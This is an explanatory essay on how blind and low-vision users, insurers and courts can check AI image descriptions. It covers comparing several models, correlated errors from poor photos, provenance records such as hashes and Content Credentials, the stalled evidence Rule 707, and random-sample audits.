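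Background knowledge works well for catching some errors. Frequent users of text-reading apps know that "dot corn" means "dot com", and one man knew that his local bar didn't sell the brands an app had listed. But when an app read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1 instead of January 10, nothing about the date seemed odd. Dey and colleagues point out that people have the least knowledge to check with when they most need an independent judgement.

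The most dependable checks don't rely on the model. One man asked an app to read the extension number on his office phone, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor, so he knew the number was wrong. Another interviewee scans a product's barcode, then checks whether the AI's description matches the result.

A sighted person can also notice things that nobody asked about, express doubt, and look again. When a mistake could be serious, most of the people in these studies ask someone they trust or a volunteer on a video call. Asking takes time and means giving up some privacy, and over half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said they rarely or never check product descriptions this way. People also have to recognize in advance when a mistake would be serious. One respondent learned that an app had confused tinned pears with peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

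### Comparing nine descriptions

Using a second app is laborious, and the result can be hard to interpret. When one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees photographed a room, one app mentioned a clock and another a hat, which left her unsure whether either was there. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that makes such comparisons automatically. It collects three descriptions of an image from each of three models and shows the differences in three ways:

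- a list of all nine descriptions
- one merged description that includes the alternatives, such as a chair that is "red, pink, or magenta"
- a summary of what the models agree on, what they disagree on and what only one of them mentions

Fifteen blind and low-vision people each checked descriptions of nine images, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that were wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion. They had a single description for three of the images, the list for another three, and the merged description with the summary for the other three.

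| Claims that people flagged | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Matters of opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

With the merged description and summary, people flagged 4.9 times as many claims as with a single description. False alarms also increased, though they made up a smaller share of the total. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models' descriptions included it. The other descriptions covered different parts of the crowded map and did not contradict the statement.

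Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more mistakes to find, which means the 4.9 does not measure how many more errors people would catch in a given description. The experiment does show that people had little basis for judging a description without others to compare it with. When they had one description, their most common reason for flagging something was a lack of detail. One woman judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among those with the most factual errors.

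Comparison also lowered people's average rating of the descriptions' reliability, from 5.8 out of 7 to 3.9. That was probably an improvement for these images, but the experiment can't show whether people would also trust good descriptions of easy images less. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred getting the differences. Most found the full list exhausting, because a screen reader reads it line by line and they had to remember the earlier descriptions.

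Unlike most ways of checking, this one can also reveal omissions. One man learned that a photograph of a dragonfly was out of focus because one of the models mentioned it. If each of nine descriptions of the junction independently had a 20% chance of mentioning the red light, there would be an 87% chance that at least one mentioned it.

### When the models are wrong together

One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about anything all the models agreed on. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

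Suppose three models each get the colour of a traffic light wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all their errors have the same cause, they fail on the same photographs, so all three are wrong 10% of the time.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that something misleads all three models at once, and let r be the chance that a model makes a mistake of its own when nothing does. Then

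each model's error rate = q + (1 − q) × r = 0.1

chance that all three are wrong = q + (1 − q) × r³

| Share of each model's errors with a common cause | All three wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Half | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the light is either red or green, so three wrong answers always agree. Even if only a tenth of the errors have a common cause, all three models are wrong about eleven times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adding more models would barely help, because the common cause would affect them too.

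Different AI tools can share sources of error. At the time of Garg and colleagues' study, the three AI tools their respondents used most (Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT) all ran on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 class. Someone who checked one against another may have been consulting much the same model twice. Models from different companies can still share language priors because they learned from similar text. If they all receive the same photograph, its faults can affect all their descriptions.

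### Blurred photographs, and who gets the blame

Garg and colleagues measured how much those faults matter. They had four models identify the product, brand and variety in 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people. They kept only photographs in which sighted researchers could identify the product, sometimes after searching online. They counted a description as wrong if it left out or misidentified an important detail.

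| Faults in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 wrong | Gemini 2.5 Flash wrong | Llama 3.2 90B wrong | Molmo 72B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| One, such as blur | 460 | 17.2% | 21.3% | 44.3% | 51.7% |
| Several | 670 | 30.6% | 33.1% | 63.9% | 72.2% |

Newer models may cope better with blur, but all four got much worse as a photograph's faults added up, so photo quality is a common cause of errors, like the one in the calculation above. GPT-4.1 failed on 295 of the photographs and Gemini on 351. If their errors were independent across the whole collection, both would fail on about 56. If their errors were independent only within each row of the table, both would fail on about 85. Differences in photo quality alone would raise the number of shared failures by about half, and the true number could be higher. A user who wants a second opinion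 from another app would do better to take a new photograph for it.

Users know that poor photographs cause errors, and some blame themselves. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees said, "It's garbage in, garbage out", explaining that the AI can't identify an object if the lighting or distance is wrong. The researchers call this *self-blame bias*. They interviewed only six people, so they can't say how common it is, but one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees also wondered whether the inaccuracy came from her "picture taking skills".

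These users are partly right, since GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 25% when the photographs had faults. But sighted people could still identify those products, so a better model could have too. If a photograph is illegible, the model should decline to answer, but in the diary study GPT-4o often gave confident answers about text that nobody could have read.

A user who blames a wrong description on how she held the camera will take another picture, which may help, but she won't become more cautious about the model's next answer. She also can't easily tell whether the photograph or the model was at fault. Only six of Garg and colleagues' 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph wasn't good enough, even after the app had told them that it wasn't. Many wanted the app to explain how to fix the problem while they were still holding the camera.

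### Exploring by touch or by questions

Some designs let users explore an image instead of just listening to a description. With ImageExplorer, a 2022 system by Jaewook Lee and colleagues, people move a finger over an image to find out what is in each part. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), Kim, Oskiper and colleagues report that blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored images this way than when they read AI-written captions. A caption that mentions a dog on a sofa is easier to doubt if the user explores the image and finds no sofa. But if the software that labels the parts makes the same mistake as the software that writes the caption, exploring the image will seem to confirm the mistake.

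TouchingSpace avoids this problem by using maps instead of photographs. The system, described in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026), turns a laptop's trackpad into a map that vibrates when the user's finger enters a building or park. Users can also ask a model about the place. Its answers matched the map data for 83% of 393 test questions, so users had good reason to check them. The 14 participants could check an answer by moving a finger from one place to another, and some did. This check was independent of the model because the shapes came from public map data. A photograph comes with no such data, so a model has to find an object, such as a traffic light, before anyone can touch it.

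People more often explore an image by asking questions. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 conversations between 11 blind people and Be My AI. The typical conversation had three turns and the longest had 21. Asking questions helps people get the details they need, but there is little sign that it makes them sceptical. In the diary study, trust stayed fairly high even though more than a fifth of the answers contained something false. Participants in *Say It My Way* wanted a separate way to verify answers when the stakes were high.

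Another weakness of asking questions is that, even if every answer is true, people can miss features they don't know to ask about. Kim and colleagues had ten blind and low-vision people ask about 3D computer models of objects and then copy them in clay. Sighted researchers played the AI, reading from prepared scripts. The participants got a good general impression of the objects but often couldn't specify a change to the design, because that depended on such features. On the touchable map, by contrast, people came across places they had never heard of. A blind assessor who asks only about the car and the bicycle wouldn't learn that there is a traffic light at the junction, but she might find it by running her finger over the junction, if the software had labelled it.

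## Keeping the original available and tied to each statement

A sighted colleague can tell the blind assessor in seconds which lamp is lit, if the insurer still has the photograph and knows it is the one the model described. But some claims take years to settle. By then, somebody may have replaced the file with a smaller copy, the model may no longer be available, and an employee may have corrected the description without keeping the earlier wording.

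### What to keep

To let someone check a description later, an insurer would have to save seven things.

| Item | What it can expose | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| The unaltered photograph | False statements and missing facts | The lit lamp is red |
| A hash of the file | Any change since the insurer computed the hash | Somebody has cropped out the signal |
| The version the model received | Detail lost in shrinking or cropping, or a failed upload | The lamp is only four pixels wide |
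| The prompt and any text sent with it | A narrow or leading question | The prompt asked only about damage |
| The model's version and settings | Faults common to one version | Later tests show that this version often misreads signals |
| The first output | Whether a mistake came from the model or a person | The model wrote "red" and an employee changed it to "green" |
| Later edits, with names and times | Who changed the text, and when | The edit came just after the driver telephoned |

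A cryptographic *hash* is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits however large the file is, and changing a single pixel changes about half of them. The insurer can check the photograph years later by computing the hash again and comparing it with the original hash.

A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the insurer computed the first hash. If the driver had retouched the lamp before sending the photograph, the hashes would still match. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since saving the picture in another format also changes the hash. Anyone who can replace both the photograph and the stored hash can hide a change, so the insurer should also give a copy of the hash to someone else, such as the driver's lawyer.

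The first output needs to be saved because nobody can reliably recreate it. The model's word choice is partly random, and companies retire old versions of their models. If a police department's software deletes the first draft of an officer's report, the department can't reliably recover it by running the recording through the software again.

### From a statement to a place in the source

The record can tie each statement to the part of the source that supports it. For a document, it can give a page number and a rectangle on the page. For photographs and recordings, W3C published a standard notation in 2012. In a photograph, "xywh=3240,560,120,200" means a rectangle 120 pixels wide and 200 high, whose top left corner is 3,240 pixels from the left edge and 560 from the top. In a recording, "t=12,14" means the part from 12 to 14 seconds.

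Models often work from a shrunken copy of an image, so software has to convert the coordinates, or the link could point to the wrong part of the original. At its high-detail setting, GPT-6 Astra receives a photograph 4,032 pixels wide as a copy 1,834 pixels wide, so the software must multiply each coordinate by about 2.2. A lamp 1,500 pixels from the left in the copy is about 3,300 pixels from the left in the original.

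Times in a recording need a similar correction, because the notation counts seconds from the start of the file, while a traffic signal's log uses clock time. If the light turned red half a second before the impact and the camera's clock could be off by two seconds, comparing the recording's clock with the log won't show whether the red light or the impact came first.

The record should also separate observations from inferences. A viewer can confirm or reject an *observation* by looking at the linked part of the source. An *inference* depends on further information, which the record should name. "The lit lamp is red" is an observation, but "the driver ran a red light" also depends on what colour the light was when he crossed the line. The difference is easy to miss. In "A silver car has stopped beside a fallen bicycle", "stopped" is an inference, because a fast shutter makes a moving car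 look stationary.

A record for the junction might look like this.

| Subject | Type of entry | Linked part | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lit lamp facing the car is red | Observation | Signal | A person agreed after looking at the original |
| The front wheels are past the stop line | Observation | Wheels and line | A person agreed after looking at the original |
| The car hit the bicycle | Inference from their positions | Car and bicycle | Open: ask the driver and any witnesses |
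| The light was red when the car crossed the line | Inference from the lit lamp | Signal | Open: get the timing log |
| Registration number | Illegible in the model's copy | Number plate | Open: enlarge the original |
| Pedestrian signal | Not examined | None | Open: look at the original |

With the last entry, the assessor doesn't have to guess why the description leaves something out. "Not examined" is different from "there is no pedestrian signal", which is a claim about the whole photograph and could be false. The model is a poor choice for writing these entries because, if it overlooked the signal, it will probably also leave it off a list of things it didn't examine. Software can write them more reliably by going through the insurer's fixed list of questions and entering "not examined" wherever no answer links to a part of the picture.

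### A document reader with links

*Beyond Alternative Text* (Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer, 2026) describes a working prototype, designed for blind people who read scientific papers, that keeps several of these items. An institution first runs a program that saves an unchanged copy of the PDF, its hash and the settings used. The program sends the whole PDF to a large model, which describes each figure, table and equation and lists the numbers in them. A reader can then ask questions on an ordinary laptop, where search software finds the relevant records and a small model uses them to write an answer. The answer links to the records for the figures or tables it draws on.

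They tried it on the 16-page paper that announced the first detection of gravitational waves. The large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 14 items to describe, and the program stored 167 rows of data from them. The researchers had told the model to distinguish values the paper reports from those the model estimated by looking at a graph. For example, the mass of one black hole, 36 times that of the sun, comes from a table, while the values at the ends of a curve are visual estimates. This is a useful way to separate observation from inference, but the software doesn't check the model's labels or numbers against the PDF.

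One question was about a graph with two vertical axes. The search found the right records, which put velocity on the left axis and separation on the right, but the small model swapped them. A reader who followed the link could catch this mistake. If the large model had swapped the axes while preparing the records, the link would lead to the same mistake. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer point out that "an incorrect value can be stored consistently in every file" and warn that the references do not establish that an answer is correct.

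The links lead to the large model's descriptions, and nothing marks the relevant region of the original figure. The links are also attached to the whole answer, so the reader has to work out which record supports which statement. The software rejects any answer containing a number that is in neither the question nor the selected records, but it can't detect when a number from either source is attached to the wrong quantity. The researchers haven't yet tested the system with blind people, who might not find it practical to check an answer by opening a data file or the original PDF.

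### When the file is real and the story is false

Even a perfect record of what happened to a photograph after it reached the insurer can't establish who took it, where or when. A photograph of another junction might show a silver car, a bicycle and a red light just as clearly.

Chatbots are an unreliable way to find out whether an image is real. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was about to publish articles on. In August, it reported that it had found 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

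AI systems also assigned the wrong place or date to real recordings. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also named a street, a date and the Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted the video first. Even an accurate description of the flames could mislead someone seeking information about an attack on Israel if it came with the wrong location.

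These 39 errors don't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't report how many answers it assessed, and the claims it investigates are unusually likely to be false. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is important because a model given only a link may never have received the picture. A record of what each model received would show which errors were about pictures it had been given.

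Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, and some of the chatbots had already corrected themselves by citing those articles. The retest therefore doesn't show how the newer models would have done before anyone published a correction.

Chatbots may do better with false stories in text. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they did surprisingly well. For example, NPR asked them why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR drew on fact-checks from the company NewsGuard, so the stories had already been investigated, which may have made them easier.

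People can often establish where a picture came from by comparing it with other evidence. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* exposed the fake window by comparing it with real photographs of the damage. For the junction, the assessor could compare the buildings and road markings with street-level photographs, and the damage to the bumper with the car itself. She also has to check that the caption is true. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026), and the rest includes genuine footage with a false caption.

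### Signed records of origin

A camera can also record a photograph's origin when it takes the picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for doing this. The records usually appear under the name *Content Credentials*.

The camera computes a hash of the picture, combines it with statements about the device, the time and perhaps the place, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the manufacturer or another signer. If somebody changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the signed hash. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, such as "cropped", that refers back to the earlier one.

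A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed this picture and these statements, and that neither has changed since. It doesn't make the statements true. The camera's clock may be wrong, the scene may be staged, or the photographer may have pointed the camera at a screen showing a fake. The signing system can also have faults. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found that its multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture taken with a camera that had no credentials.

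Content Credentials are easy to lose. Many websites and messaging apps remove them when they compress a picture, and a screenshot creates a new file without them. Some systems add an invisible watermark, or store a fingerprint of the picture, so that software can find the signed record again in a database. Many genuine photographs never had credentials, so missing credentials are weak evidence of a fake. The assessor should ask whoever took the photograph for the file from the camera, since a copy sent by phone may have lost its record.

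### Originals and summaries in court

Rule 1002 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally requires a party to prove a recording's contents with the original. Rule 1006 makes an exception for material too voluminous for the court to examine conveniently. A party may prove the contents of such material with a summary, but must make the originals or duplicates available for the other parties to examine or copy. The judge can also order the party to bring them to court.

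The single photograph of the junction is not voluminous, so a description could not replace it under Rule 1006. A summary of hundreds of hours of body-camera footage might qualify. The other side would then get a chance to check the summary, though the rule doesn't require them to.

Proposed Rule 707 would hold some AI output to the reliability standards for expert testimony. It would apply when a party offers the output without an expert witness and the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The rule would probably cover an AI reading of the cyclist's X-ray but not an AI's statement that the light is red, which a person can see without expertise.

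The rule is not in force. The advisory committee responsible for it reviewed public comments in May 2026 and decided not to recommend action, according to its chair's report (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Instead, it redrafted the rule and planned to consult technology experts. In June, the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and study (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need the rule (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

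The redraft is still a useful guide to what a judge might want to know. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the committee's note, judges would review "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An insurer with the seven items in the table above could answer most of these questions.

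In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI. A party who calls a recording fake would first need enough evidence to support a finding that it is. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, and a hash or signed record could help. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because courts have seen few cases. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Lawyers can already challenge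 a digital file's provenance, chain of custody or integrity, as Starling Lab (2026) points out.

### Checking a sample

If an insurer's model writes 10,000 statements a month, nobody will check them all, but a random sample can show roughly how many are wrong. If a share p of the statements is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is

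0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 1% or more of the statements were wrong, a sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. An error-free sample of that size therefore supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after an error-free sample of n statements is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 statements.

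| Errors found in 300 statements | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

These limits assume that the checker catches every error in the sample. If she catches only 80%, the limit after a clean sample rises from 1% to 1.25%. The insurer also has to pick the statements individually. Thirty descriptions of ten statements each would provide less information, because errors tend to occur together in the same description. The result applies only to the model version and the kind of photograph in the sample, so the insurer needs a new sample when either changes.

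A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 statements give the colour of a traffic light, and 10 of those are wrong. Those errors are only 0.1% of all statements, and a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including any of them. Checking all 200 traffic light statements would take less work than checking the sample, and could find all ten errors. An insurer should use the random sample to estimate the overall error rate and separately check the statements that could decide a claim.

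Neither check can find omissions, because both start from what the model wrote. To find omissions, the insurer has to draw a random sample of photographs. The checker answers the fixed list of questions from each photograph before reading its description, then looks for those answers in the text. If the checker finds no omissions in 300 photographs, that is evidence that fewer than 1% of descriptions omit a fact covered by the list. The sample should come from all the photographs the insurer received, including any the model did not describe.

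### Privacy, storage and time

Keeping originals creates a privacy risk. The silver-car sentence identifies nobody, but the photograph may show the cyclist's injuries, bystanders' faces and several number plates. An insurer can restrict access to the original and give most employees a blurred copy with its own hash. But blurring can remove evidence, so somebody must be able to open the original in a dispute. A signed record that includes a name and location could also endanger a person who has photographed a crime.

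Sending the source to an outside model creates another copy to keep track of. In Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer's system, the reader's questions stay on the laptop, but the full PDF goes to an outside service during preparation. The system can delete that copy afterwards, but this setting is off by default.

Photographs are cheap to store, but video costs much more. Ten 4-megabyte photographs for each of 100,000 claims take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. If 1,000 police officers each record four hours of video a day for 200 days, at 2 gigabytes an hour, they produce 1,600 terabytes a year. The hashes, prompts and drafts are tiny by comparison, so deleting them saves almost no space.

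Software can create most of the record, but people have to do the checking. Checking a sample of 300 statements takes five hours at one minute each. Examining 300 photographs against a list of questions takes 25 hours at five minutes each.

An organization that can't keep every original could keep those from disputed cases and a random sample of the rest. It should draw that sample when the files arrive. If an insurer deletes the photographs from settled claims before drawing the sample, it can no longer check whether a description left out a red light and led it to settle a claim wrongly.
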